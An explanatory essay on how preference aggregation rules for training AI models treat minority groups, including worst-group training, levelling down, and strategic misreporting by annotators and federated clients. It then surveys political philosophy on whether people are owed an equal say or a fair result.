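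A year later, the same researchers obtained better results with adaptive weights. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) keeps a running average $h$ of each group's scores and sets the group's weight in proportion to $e^{(1-h)/0.1}$, so a group with an average of 0.7 has 2.7 times the weight of a group with 0.8. No group's weight falls to zero. The rule now switches to a plain average only when the index of similarity reaches 0.99.

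They tested APPA on three language models, using survey data from different countries and from US demographic groups. The table shows the worst-served group's score for ranking answers. The "Before" scores were measured after training on the most popular answers but before any training on groups' scores.

| Groups and model | Before | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
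| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| American groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| American groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| American groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 28% over averaging for the worst-served group, matches the first row. The advantage is much smaller for American groups, and two of the three models did at least as well for the worst-served group before any of this training. When the models predicted the share of people choosing each answer, the worst-served country's score under APPA was 0.84 with Gemma and 0.83 with Llama, compared with 0.81 and 0.80 under averaging.

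It is hard to say which of the two papers shows the effect of averaging more accurately. Both tuned Gemma-2-2B on the same survey, but averaging gave the worst-served country a score of 0.47 in the first and 0.36 in the second. Neither results table shows how much scores vary between training runs, so chance could explain some of the difference. The countries' answers were also partly simulated, since each group's scores came from a model that predicts its opinions.

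These tests do avoid the problem of noise, because the target is a group's whole distribution of answers, or a ranking based on it. A model could match a divided country as perfectly as a united one, so a low score reflects a poor match with the group as a whole, not disagreement among its members.

### Levelling down

A common objection to equal error is that it can lead to levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many standard fairness methods do this. In the example with noise, suppose the chatbot knows which group a user belongs to and has a separate setting for each group. It can then give each group its average ideal, which leaves errors of 0 and 0.5. To equalise these errors, a developer would have to move the first group's setting about 0.71 away from what everyone in that group wants, which would raise the group's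 error to 0.5 without helping anybody.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to this for four reasons. It harms the better-served group for no reason, which is especially serious in areas such as medicine, where accuracy is valuable in itself. It shows a lack of concern for the people affected, and can stigmatise the disadvantaged group and weaken solidarity. It misses a chance to improve the lives of disadvantaged people, which they take to be the point of equality law and of research on fairness. And it conflicts with many theories of justice, including those that give priority to the worst off.

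The criticism applies only to cases where one group's loss isn't needed for another's gain. It doesn't apply to moving the setting from 0.2 to 0.5 in the answer-length example, because the same change that raises the majority's error lowers the minority's. Someone could still object separately to the higher average error.

Worst-group training never requires levelling down. In the earlier example, where two groups' errors fell from 30% each to 10% and 25%, it favours the change even though the gap grows. For this reason, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, present maximin, making the worst-off as well off as possible, as an alternative to equality. Carey and Wu classify agnostic federated learning under John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities that benefit the worst off. They describe q-FFL as a compromise between that principle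 and maximising the average, although Li and colleagues present it as a way to make accuracy more uniform.

Worst-group training can still permit levelling down, however. When the chatbot has a separate setting for each group, the highest error is 0.5 whether the first group's error is 0 or 0.5, so the rule ranks the two outcomes equally. In practice, the first group's weight shrinks toward zero, and training may do little to reduce that group's error. A developer can avoid this by breaking ties in favour of the model with the lower second-highest error, and so on down the list. Using q-FFL with a finite $q$ also works, because its objective improves whenever any group's loss falls and no other group's rises.

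Equality is easier to check than maximin. Hertweck and colleagues point out that an observer can tell whether a distribution is equal by looking at it, but can't tell whether it is the best for the worst off without knowing what else was possible. An auditor could therefore confirm from test results alone that a chatbot's errors are equal. The auditor would have to know what other models the developer could have trained to confirm that the developer had done as much as possible for the worst-served group.

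Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. Hertweck and colleagues discuss a case that shows why a threshold can matter. Ten people each need five units of medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If the medicine is divided equally, everyone gets four units and dies. Maximizing the smallest share has the same result, so the case also counts against maximin, at least if we measure units of medicine instead of survival.

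A minimum standard can make the setting respond only to the minority's ideal, even when the setting is closer to what the majority wants. In the answer-length example, suppose the developer minimises average error but allows no group's error to exceed 0.36. The setting is then 0.4, which is 0.6 away from the minority's ideal. If that ideal rises by 0.1, the setting has to rise by 0.1 to stay within the limit. A slight change in the majority's ideal doesn't move the setting. No setting could meet the limit for a group with a noise floor of 0.5, so a developer who sets minimum standards also has to estimate noise.

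## Which rules can a group exploit by misreporting its preferences?

Averaging and worst-group training reward groups for exaggerating their preferences, but taking the median doesn't. Training that gives more weight to groups with high error also rewards a group for appearing to disagree with itself. Some rules remove these incentives, but they tend to leave out how strongly people feel or to favor the majority.

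### Exaggeration

Take the three groups that want 0, 1 and 10 paragraphs of explanation, with equal weights, and suppose that each group simply tells the developer what it wants. The table shows what the group at 1 can achieve if the other two are honest:

| Rule | Setting if everyone is honest | Best report for the group at 1 | Resulting setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.67 | −7 | 1 |
| Worst-group | 5 | −8 | 1 |
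| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Small lies are useless to this group under the worst-group rule, but a large enough lie gives it exactly what it wants.

A group can't request −7 paragraphs, but a group that answers comparisons can exaggerate by always choosing the shorter output, even when it is too short. If reports have to lie between 0 and 10, the group at 1 can lower the mean only to 3.33, by reporting 0, and it can't affect the worst-group result. But limits don't always protect the worst-group rule. If the groups wanted 2, 5 and 8, the group at 2 could lower the setting from 5 to 4 by reporting 0.

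Limits on reports also make it possible to predict what happens when everybody exaggerates. In *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, Hossain and Shah (2020) proved that, with limits, a broad class of rules, including squared loss, has exactly one stable outcome, which no participant can improve for themselves by changing only their own report. In the three-group example, the stable reports under the mean are 0, 0 and 10, and the setting is 3.33. Hossain and Shah also found a connection between these outcomes and rules that nobody can manipulate. Here, 3.33 is also the median of the three true ideals and two extra votes at 3.33 and 6.67, so averaging the exaggerated reports gives the same result as a kind of median of the true ideals. Without limits, the groups at 1 and 10 would keep making more extreme reports in response to each other.

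### Why the median resists manipulation

The economist Hervé Moulin's argument for the median assumes that a group likes a setting less the further it is from the group's ideal in either direction. The group at 10 is above the median of 1. Any other report above 1 leaves the median unchanged, and a report below 1 moves it further from 10. The reverse holds for the group at 0, and the group at 1 already has its ideal. Moulin also proved that if people report only their ideals, and a rule treats them alike, gives nobody a reason to misreport, and never picks a setting when another would be better for everyone, then the rule must take the median of the reports, with or without fixed extra votes.

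*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) adapts an older result that generalizes this principle. A rule is truthful if an honest report always gets you your favourite of the results you could obtain, given the other people's reports. Under the median, when the others report 0 and 10, the group whose favourite setting is 1 can obtain any setting from 0 to 10, and an honest report gets it 1. Under the mean, it can obtain any setting, but an honest report gets it 3.67 rather than 1.

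This protection is for individuals. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026) notes that earlier work showed that absolute loss, which produces the median, is truthful for participants who supply one data point each. Suppose instead that one company supplies data for three users who want 0, 0 and 10, and another for two users who both want 4. The median is 4, and the distances between it and what the first company's users want add up to 14. If that company misreports the 10 as a 0, the median falls to 0 and the total distance to 10, so the result is closer on average to what its users want.

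When a model has several features, taking the median of each weight separately still keeps any individual from gaining by misreporting, but Feffer and colleagues point out that people who coordinate can manipulate it. With the geometric median, which gives every voter the same influence, even a single voter can sometimes gain by misreporting.

### Looking badly served

When weights depend on loss, a group can gain by raising its loss without changing the average of its reports. In the earlier example with noise, two groups had equal weight and wanted 0 and 1 on average, and genuine disagreement in the second group moved the worst-group setting from 0.5 to 0.75. Suppose instead that everyone in the second group wants exactly 1, but half of them report 0 and half report 2. Their average is still 1, but no setting can bring their error on these reports below 1, so worst-group training moves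 the setting from 0.5 to 1, the value they want. With fixed weights and squared loss, the same misreporting doesn't change the setting. Under q-FFL, the compromise between average and worst-group training, it moves the setting from 0.5 to 0.69 when $q$ is 1.

A similar trick works with comparisons. Suppose that one group always prefers formal answers, an equally large group always prefers casual ones, and both always prefer correct spelling. If everyone is honest, worst-group training produces a reward model that predicts a 50% preference for formal answers and a 100% preference for correct spelling. If the group that likes casual answers instead chooses at random when comparing spelling, its loss rises and training gives it about 60% of the weight. The predictions become 40% for formal answers and 70% for correct spelling. A chatbot tuned hard toward this reward model always answers casually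 and still spells correctly, so the group that misreported gets both things it prefers.

A group would gain nothing from either lie if the developer compared excess errors, because the fake disagreement would count as part of the group's noise floor.

Federated clients may be able to gain weight by misreporting their losses or fairness scores, without faking any data. *FUSE* (2026) describes a version of q-FFL in which each client multiplies its update by its loss to the power $q$ and sends only the product, so the server can't see the loss. With $q$ at 5, a client that doubles its claimed loss multiplies its weight by 32. *Fairis* (2026) reports a related weakness in a rule that adjusts weights according to clients' fairness scores. A client that keeps reporting the score the rule rewards can end up with all the weight.

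### When the majority lies too

Feffer and colleagues study what happens when both groups misreport their preference vectors and the developer averages them. If only the minority lies, it gains. A minority with a share $\alpha$ of the population can turn the average away from the majority's vector by up to

$$\sin^{-1}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

For a minority of 20%, this is 14.5 degrees. The best lie raises the minority's share of disputes from 18% to 24% when the groups are 60 degrees apart, and from 2% to 9% when they are 170 degrees apart.

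The majority has a stronger reply. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point exactly along the majority's true vector. At a stable outcome, the 20% minority reports a vector at right angles to the majority's true one, the majority's report leans 14.5 degrees the other way, and the majority wins every dispute. Returning to honesty doesn't help the minority if the majority keeps leaning. When the groups' true vectors are 120 degrees apart, for example, the minority's honest report turns the average about 2 degrees further from what the minority wants.

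Stable outcomes exist only if the angle between the groups is less than 180 degrees minus the minority's maximum turn. The limit is about 165 degrees for a minority of 20% and 125 degrees for a minority of 45%. Above this limit, the groups are so nearly opposed that the minority can gain by rotating the average in either direction. When the majority leans one way to compensate, the minority switches to the other side, so neither group settles on a report.

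Feffer and colleagues argue informally that this doesn't require collusion if people know which way the average points and how large the groups are. That seems to overestimate individuals' motivation to lie, since one person's lie hardly moves the average of a million vectors. The result is more plausible for organised groups.

### Lies about comparisons

Annotators usually answer comparisons instead of reporting vectors, but a group can still gain from a simple lie. Kim and colleagues show that a standard reward model ranks outputs in the same order as the Borda count, at least when all pairs come up equally often. Suppose 60% of people rank three outputs A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, A, C. A wins 80% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%, so a chatbot tuned heavily to maximize the reward model's score always gives A. If the 40% falsely choose C over A, A's average falls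 to 60%, below B's 70%, and the chatbot always gives B.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda, such as choosing the output that beats every other in a majority vote, or minimising the greatest regret. The majority-vote rule would keep A here. Feffer and colleagues suspect that minimising the greatest regret of any group is also open to strategic voting.

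Kim and colleagues' own method, which produces outputs roughly in proportion to the number of people who like each one best, also defeats this lie. It gives A 60% of the time and B 40% whether or not the minority is honest. More generally, they prove that if a group with a population share of $w_k$ misreports its preferences, the probability of its favourite output is at most

$$\frac{u_k}{u_k + 1 - w_k} \le \frac{1 + w_k}{2}$$

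where $u_k$ is that output's support in its worst comparison. The general limit for a group of 20% is 60%, three times its share, which is not much protection. The tighter limit is more useful. If $u_k$ is 0.3, the group can't get its favourite more than 27% of the time. In their test with film rankings, manipulation raised the probability of a group's favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning. The gain was less than 0.1 points under one version of their method.

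The bound concerns only a group's favourite, so it doesn't measure how much the group benefits. In the earlier example with a popular compromise, 80% ranked three outputs in the order A, C, B and 20% ranked them B, C, A. By reporting B, A, C, the minority could raise the share of its favourite from 17% to 20%. But this would eliminate the compromise, C, and lower the minority's satisfaction from 0.32 to 0.20.

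### What truthfulness costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-served group, can be manipulated. Suppose output A scores 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, while B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. Ann cares only about detail, and Ben cares equally about both. A gives each of them a reward of 0.5, while B gives Ann 0.75 and Ben 0.375, so the rule picks A. If Ann pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, her apparent reward from A drops to 0. The rule then picks B, which raises her actual reward from 0.5 to 0.75.

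In one constructed example, a single dishonest labeller destroys nearly all the value of a model trained to maximise average reward. The labeller claims to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody but is prominent in the labeller's favourite output. The example depends on the other labellers having much milder preferences, so scaling everyone's preferences to the same length would limit the damage.

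Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, the worst-case result of any truthful method is at most $1/k$ of the best achievable total. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite output, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and there is a compromise worth 0.9 to everyone. The compromise is worth 9 in total, while any one person's favourite is worth only 1. A classic theorem in voting theory shows that a truthful deterministic rule with three or more possible results must let one person decide. Truthful rules that use chance can only be mixtures of such rules and rules that choose between a fixed pair of options, and these can't reliably select the compromise either.

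To get around this, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a model can adjust each feature independently. Their method estimates each labeller's weights separately, takes the median of each weight, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. With $k$ labellers, $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeller, the most that anyone can gain by lying is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The bound on the loss of average reward has two parts, proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ and $k\sqrt{d/n}$. Adding labellers reduces the first part but increases the second. With ten times as many labellers, each must make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant.

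The accuracy result relies on the median approaching the average as more people take part. This assumption is reasonable if preferences are spread evenly around the average. It fails in the answer-length example, where 80% want 0 and 20% want 1, because the average is 0.2 and the median is 0 however many people we ask. Under a rule that nobody can manipulate, a persistent minority may therefore lose every time.

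Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary RLHF under different assumptions. In their model, the chatbot chooses between two options with the probabilities that the reward model predicts. They prove that people do as well on average as if the chatbot picked an annotator at random for each question and followed that person's choice. If everyone would honestly choose the same option every time, lying can only hurt them. But someone who is uncertain, and would honestly choose A 60% of the time, can gain by choosing it every time. The result doesn't cover hard tuning, so the lie about A and C can still succeed there.

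Choosing one person at random to decide is also truthful, but it ignores how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting total welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible, for example when a few people care intensely and everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. The loss was limited in four datasets of real preferences. On kidney allocation and food donation, people differed more in how strongly they felt than in what they wanted.

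### How realistic is this?

Paid annotators rarely know how a developer will combine their answers or what other people have chosen, and many will never use the finished model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model annotators as saving effort by answering some comparisons at random, not as trying to steer the result. They cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, and recommend checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves and paying bonuses accordingly. Such checks could catch random answers, but not someone who consistently chooses C over A. Under loss-based weighting, careless annotators can also raise their group's weight without meaning to.

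Payments can also encourage misreporting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that encourage honest answers even when nobody can check them, including some based on agreement between participants. But if a scheme simply pays annotators for matching each other and 80% prefer A, one who prefers B will earn more by choosing A.

People exaggerate their preferences when the benefit is obvious. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had laboratory participants vote on how to divide a budget between projects. When the mean of the votes set the budget, participants cast extreme votes, as theory predicts, in situations where the best strategy was easy to identify. Results for the median were mixed. Organised users of a chatbot would have a stake in the outcome, and a campaign could give them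 a simple instruction, such as always choosing the shorter answer.

Federated clients can misreport because they know the training method and the server never sees their data. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows that a client can gain by exaggerating its updates even if it only wants an accurate model for its own data. In one example, four clients prefer settings of 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and the client at 2 has three times the weight of each of the others. If all four report honestly, the setting is 1.25. If the client at 0 triples its updates, the setting falls to 0.94, which cuts that client's squared error by 44% and doubles that of the client at 2. When many clients exaggerate at once, error can rise for everyone. *Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (2021) found that unusual clients with large datasets can benefit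 from amplifying their updates by a large factor.

When clients are weighted by how much data they have, they can also overstate the amount. In the answer-length example, a minority that doubled its declared data would raise its weight from a fifth to a third. *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025) proposes estimating the true amount from clients' updates, which improved the shared model's performance by an average of 3.17% when clients misreported. Chakarov and colleagues instead charge clients so that exaggeration is unprofitable, and this worked in simulations with images, tweets and Shakespeare's plays.

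## Do people have a claim to a say or to a result?

Philosophers of democracy disagree about whether people have a claim to equal power over collective decisions or to decisions that treat them as equals. The best arguments for a say support equal votes, but they don't support equal influence over what other people think. Several of these arguments also don't easily explain what a democracy owes to a minority that votes but always loses.

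### Impact, influence and equal concern

The usual terms for this disagreement come from a 1987 article by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. People who hold what he called a "detached" view of democracy judge a political system only by how it distributes power, so they think equal votes matter in themselves. Those who hold a "dependent" view judge it by whether its decisions are likely to treat everyone with equal concern, and they think equal votes matter because governments tend to neglect people who can't vote.

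Power can also mean two things, impact or influence. Dworkin, in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution*, defines a person's impact as the difference they can make on their own, by voting one way instead of another. Their influence also includes the difference they can make by getting others to vote as they do. Rosenkrantz, in *Equality in Politics*, says that influence is equal if everyone has the same formal power over the decision and nobody has any further means of determining how others vote.

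Equal impact is too weak a standard for democracy. If a censor bans one person's opinions and allows another's, both people still have one vote, and so equal impact. Equal impact is also impossible between citizens and officials, because senators vote on laws and most people don't. Equal influence avoids both problems, at least in principle. If senators always voted as most of their constituents wished, a senator's own support for a tax cut would make it no more likely to pass than any other constituent's support would.

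Dworkin still thinks that equal influence is a bad ideal. He calls some questions preference-sensitive, meaning that the right answer depends on what people want. If a town has money for either a baseball stadium or an ice rink, it should probably build whichever more people would use. The answer to other questions, such as whether capital punishment is wrong, doesn't depend on how many people hold each opinion. Dworkin wants officials to lead public opinion on these questions instead of obeying it.

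Dworkin also doubts that unequal influence is what bothers people about the political power of the very rich. They may object instead to the unjust distribution of wealth behind it. He imagines a society where wealth is distributed fairly, but some people have more influence because they spent more of their share on campaigns, studied the issues harder or won others' trust by their achievements. He sees nothing wrong with that. He adds that someone who enters politics to get the right answer can't sensibly stop arguing after persuading their fair share of people, and that such a limit would reduce politics to pointless deference.

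These arguments count against equal influence but not against equal opportunity for influence. Two of the three kinds of people in Dworkin's imagined society, the campaigners and the students, used their opportunities more than others did. The arguments are also about persuasion, and giving each person one vote doesn't stop anyone from arguing as hard as they like.

Dworkin himself accepts something close to equal votes. His principle of participation requires everyone to have a role in politics, and forbids rules that limit the force of that role because of assumptions about a person's worth or ability. This permits some departures from one person, one vote, possibly including districts that give extra voting power to groups with special needs. His principle of stake requires collective decisions to show equal concern for everyone's interests. The decisions must fit some good-faith interpretation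 of equal concern, though they don't have to be just. Dworkin says there is "no democracy at all" when a majority takes everything for itself and ignores a racial minority.

Dworkin therefore asks for both a say and a result, but sets a minimum for each instead of requiring equality. A minority could receive both minimums and still have much less influence than the majority and fare much worse under its decisions.

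### Why a say might matter in itself

People can object to how a decision was made even when the decision is good. Marmor (2003), in *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, gives the example of a father who decides to take his teenage daughter skiing. He has thought carefully about what she would enjoy, and he is right, but she can still complain that he never asked her.

The example shows that being consulted matters, but consultation is much less than an equal vote. To close the gap, Marmor argues that citizens have an equal right to autonomy, and that a fair political procedure respects this right by giving everyone an equal chance to take part. The weakness of this argument, as he points out, is that autonomy matters most where it is more important for people to choose for themselves than to choose correctly, as with careers or marriages. Many political decisions aren't like that, because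 a bad choice harms other people.

Thomas Christiano avoids this difficulty by starting his argument for equal votes from disagreement. Justice requires a society to advance its members' interests equally, but people disagree about what their interests are and how to compare them. Everyone's judgment is fallible and tends to favour their own interests and background. If a few people imposed their theory of equal treatment, the others would have good reason to suspect bias. Christiano concludes that equality has to be public, meaning that people can see that their society treats them as equals. He argues that only an equal say can achieve this while these disagreements last.

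The last step is the most questionable, because a lottery between proposals would also treat everyone alike in a way that everyone could see. Christiano can reply that a lottery ignores people's judgments, but then his argument needs not only publicity but also the premise that people's judgments deserve a hearing.

Niko Kolodny bases the claim to a say on relationships between people. His argument has three steps:

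1. People have a claim not to be subordinate to other people.
2. Someone is subordinate if they have to live under decisions that others have more opportunity to influence.
3. Equal opportunity for influence prevents this.

Kolodny's argument requires that nobody have more influence than anyone else, however little each person has. In an electorate of millions, one vote has almost no effect on the result, so it would be odd to value it for that effect. His argument also doesn't give people a claim to get what they want. A benevolent ruler who always did what the public wanted would still be their superior.

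The second step is plausible when one person has permanent and general power over another, as a lord has over a serf, but less so when the difference in power is small or temporary. A voter in a slightly smaller district has a little more power than a voter in the next district, but hardly ranks above them. The argument therefore seems to rule out large and lasting inequalities more firmly than it requires exact equality.

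Some philosophers accept equal votes but deny that people's equal moral standing justifies them. Man-kong Li (2022) argues, against Dworkin and David Estlund, that this is inconsistent for anyone who uses the same moral equality to argue for a fair distribution of resources. Rosenkrantz denies that democracy is only about distributing resources or power. People who disagree about justice also need an authority they can all recognise, and he thinks only politics can now create one. This gives even people who get bad results a reason to value a common procedure. But it doesn't determine how equal the procedure has to be, since people have recognised many unequal ones.

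### What equal power leaves open

In *Political Equality* (1989), Charles Beitz uses "the simple view" for the idea that political equality means equal power over outcomes. His main objection is that this requirement is too easy to satisfy, because many systems distribute power equally and still differ in ways that matter for fairness.

Suppose 60% of a state's voters support one party and 40% support another, and the state has ten districts of equal size. The smaller party wins no seats if supporters of both parties live evenly mixed, and four if they live apart. A mapmaker who spread the smaller party's supporters carefully, with 51% in each of seven districts, could give it seven. In all three cases, every voter has one vote in a district of the same size, so equal power can't explain why the choice of map should matter to anyone.

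A defender of the simple view could take people's actual preferences into account when measuring power. In a contest between two fixed blocs, members of the smaller one would then have no power. But equalising power in this sense requires that the smaller bloc sometimes win, which is a requirement about results. So the simple view either implies too little about the choice of map or is no longer a view about procedures alone.

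Beitz proposes that a procedure is fair if one could justify it to every citizen, given their interests in recognition as an equal, in equitable treatment and in a setting for responsible public debate. This explains why electoral maps matter, because a citizen whose party can never win has an interest in equitable treatment that giving everyone one vote doesn't protect. But the proposal gives no formula for weighing the three interests against one another, so two people who fully accept Beitz's theory can still disagree about how many seats the smaller party should get.

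### Can equality make decisions worse?

In *Political Quality*, Estlund's objection to equal influence is about the quality of decisions. He accepts that everybody should have equal formal rights, including the vote, but rejects the further demand that political influence be independent of wealth and social rank.

He argues that public debate tends to improve decisions, and that more of it is better, other things being equal. Equal influence may be achievable only by limiting how much people contribute. If the loss of debate is serious enough, everyone may have reason to accept some inequality.

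Suppose a richer and a poorer group each make 10 contributions to a debate under a strict limit. If the limit is replaced by a levy on the richer group that pays for the poorer group's campaigns, the richer group makes 30 contributions and the poorer group makes 15. The poorer group's share of the debate falls from a half to a third, but it contributes more than before, and everyone hears 45 contributions instead of 20.

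Estlund argues that an unequal arrangement could leave the poorer group with less influence and still be better for it overall, if better debate led to better decisions. A common reply is that influence is competitive, so the poorer group must lose if its share falls. Estlund answers that this considers only how much influence people have.

He also gives reasons to doubt that anyone wants equal influence for its own sake. Tossing a coin and voting without discussion both give everyone exactly the same influence, but few people would be satisfied with either. Democratic theorists also generally welcome the extra influence someone gains by persuading others with good reasons, so unequal influence can't always be an insult to other people's equality.

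The argument depends heavily on what the extra contributions contain. If the richer group's 20 additional contributions all repeat one opinion, people may be worse informed than they were under the limit. Estlund accepts that great inequality would damage decisions, so his disagreement with egalitarians is partly about how much inequality a debate can have before its decisions get worse. He argues that the trade-off is a real possibility. This is enough to refute the view that equality must always come first, but it does not show that any particular inequality is worth having.

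Estlund's argument, like Dworkin's, is mostly about what happens before a vote. Marmor proposes that different principles of equality should apply when people deliberate and when they decide, which would let someone accept both Estlund's argument and a strict rule of equal votes.

### Minorities that always lose

Losing a vote is a normal part of democracy. The harder case is a persistent minority, a group that loses nearly every vote because the same majority forms each time. Its members have equal votes but lose whenever the two groups disagree.

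Marmor uses a book club to illustrate fair procedures among people who respect each other. Suppose three members always want novels and two always want history. In any one month, a vote is a reasonable way to choose, but after a year of voting the club has read twelve novels. If the members had taken turns in proportion to their numbers, they would have read about seven novels and five histories.

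One position is that the history readers have no complaint. Dworkin attributes a similar view to the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, who thought a constitution should protect groups whose political power is reduced by discrimination or poor education. If a group has equal power and loses because its opinions are unpopular, in Dworkin's summary, "that is what democracy is about".

For Dworkin, the minority's complaint depends on how the majority treats it. That explains why losing its schools is worse for a minority than losing every vote about stamp design. But a majority could consider everyone's interests in good faith, reach its own conclusions and still win every vote. The minority would then have received equal concern in Dworkin's sense, and it isn't clear what he could say on its behalf.

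Christiano also treats persistent minorities as a limit on the authority of democratic majorities, because a group that never gets its way lives in a world that other people have arranged to suit themselves. Its members can see that their interests count for less in practice, which public equality was supposed to prevent.

The case is harder to explain with Kolodny's argument. Each history reader has exactly the same opportunity for influence as each novel reader, so no individual is superior to any other. One could say that the history readers are subordinate to the novel readers as a group. This is convincing if the majority meets beforehand and agrees to vote together, but less so if three people just happen to like novels.

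Dworkin's distinction between kinds of questions helps more here than his principle of stake does. The choice of books is preference-sensitive, and taking turns is an obvious solution because the right answer over a year plausibly includes some of what everybody wants. Taking turns makes no sense if two of the five members want to exclude people from the club because of their race. A minority's claim to a share of the results is therefore strongest where the right answer depends on what people want, and weakest where the minority is simply mistaken about what is right. (The standard of proportional agreement, under which a fifth of the population should get its way at least a fifth of the time, fits the first kind of question much better.)

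In practice, people also disagree about which questions are matters of taste and which are matters of principle. A majority that wants to keep winning has an incentive to describe matters of taste as matters of principle, and a minority that wants a turn has the opposite incentive.

### Power in proportion to stakes

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning how much it affects their interests. On this view, equal votes are right only when everyone has about the same amount at stake. The proposal also explains why people in one town don't usually vote on another town's parks.

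Its mathematical appeal is easy to show for a choice between two options. Let $d_i$ be how much better option A is for person $i$ than option B, with a negative number if B is better. If people vote for whichever option is better for them, and each vote has a weight of $|d_i|$, then the votes for A minus the votes for B come to

$$\sum_i d_i$$

This is positive exactly when A is better for people in total. Equal votes lack this property because they don't reflect how much each person gains or loses.

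Suppose that 60 people form a majority on each of 100 decisions, and the same 40 people are always on the other side:

| Kind of decision | Number | Stake of each majority member | Stake of each minority member | Equal votes | Votes weighted by stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matters equally to both | 50 | 1 | 1 | Majority wins, 60 to 40 | Majority wins, 60 to 40 |
| Matters more to the minority | 25 | 1 | 2 | Majority wins, 60 to 40 | Minority wins, 80 to 60 |
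| Matters more to the majority | 25 | 2 | 1 | Majority wins, 60 to 40 | Majority wins, 120 to 40 |

The minority gets nothing with equal votes. With weighted votes, it wins the 25 decisions it cares about most, so its members get 40% of what they had at stake, while the majority's members get 80%. The total benefit rises from 7,500 to 8,000.

Weighting by stakes helps a persistent minority only when it has more at stake than the majority does. In the example, the minority wins a decision only if each of its members has more than one and a half times as much at stake as each member of the majority. If everything mattered equally to both groups, the minority would lose all 100 decisions, as it does with equal votes. In the book club, where everyone cares equally, the members would still choose twelve novels.

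Someone also has to measure the stakes. If people report their own, they have a reason to exaggerate. If an official decides, that official has a good deal of power over the result. The choice of measure also matters. Under a 1% wealth tax, someone with $10 million pays $100,000 and someone with $50,000 pays $500, so measuring stakes in money would give the richer person 200 times as many votes. Measuring them by how much the tax affects people's lives might well give the poorer person more. Choosing between these measures means deciding how much each person's interests count, which is often the question the vote was meant to settle.

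The derivation also assumes that people vote for what benefits them. If they vote for what they think is just, the weighted total no longer measures benefit. It instead gives extra weight to the moral opinions of the people most affected, who may be better informed but also more biased. Slaveholders had a great deal at stake in abolition. Enslaved people had far more, but a principle that gives slaveholders any extra votes because of their stake still seems wrong. Its defenders would have to exclude interests that depend on injustice, and people disagree about which interests those are.

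Unequal votes would also be hard to reconcile with the arguments for a say. Few voters could check that the weights were right, so the system would lack the visible equality that Christiano wants. Dworkin notes that most past departures from equal votes reflected a belief that some people were worth more than others, so any new departure deserves suspicion. One compromise is to keep equal votes on the assumption that stakes roughly even out over many decisions. Christiano makes a similar assumption about people who share a society. The assumption is least safe for a minority whose most important interests are unusual.

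### Getting results without influence

Whether people have a claim to a say or to a result matters in practice if a group regularly gets what it wants without much influence. Some political scientists think middle-income Americans are in this position.

In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published an analysis of 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes in American policy. They compared what the government did with the preferences of people in the middle of the income distribution, people at the 90th percentile and organised interest groups. Considered alone, support from the middle predicted policy fairly well, with an estimated effect of 0.64. That estimate fell to 0.03 when the analysis also included the other two groups' preferences, while the estimate for the affluent was 0.76. The middle and the affluent mostly wanted the same things, with a correlation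 of 0.78 between their preferences, so the middle often got the policies it wanted anyway.

Later work has questioned how much this shows. When two groups' preferences are so similar, it is hard to separate their effects, and errors in measuring opinion can make one group appear to have no influence. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out in 2017 that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the questions. On those, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group got its way 47% of the time.

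That near-equality isn't evidence of equal influence, because a group can get the result it wants through luck as well as power. If Congress had settled all 185 questions by tossing a coin, each group would have won about half of them without having any influence. A group that opposes a change also wins whenever nothing happens, which further complicates the comparison.

Peter Enns argued in 2015 that the middle can be well represented by coincidence even where its level of support for policies differs from that of the affluent. Suppose that 70% of the affluent and 55% of the middle support one proposal, while 50% of the affluent and 35% of the middle support another. The gap is 15 points on each, but both groups prefer the first proposal. A government that listened only to the affluent and could adopt only one proposal would choose the one that the middle also preferred. Enns found that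 the two groups ranked policies similarly across a wide range of issues.

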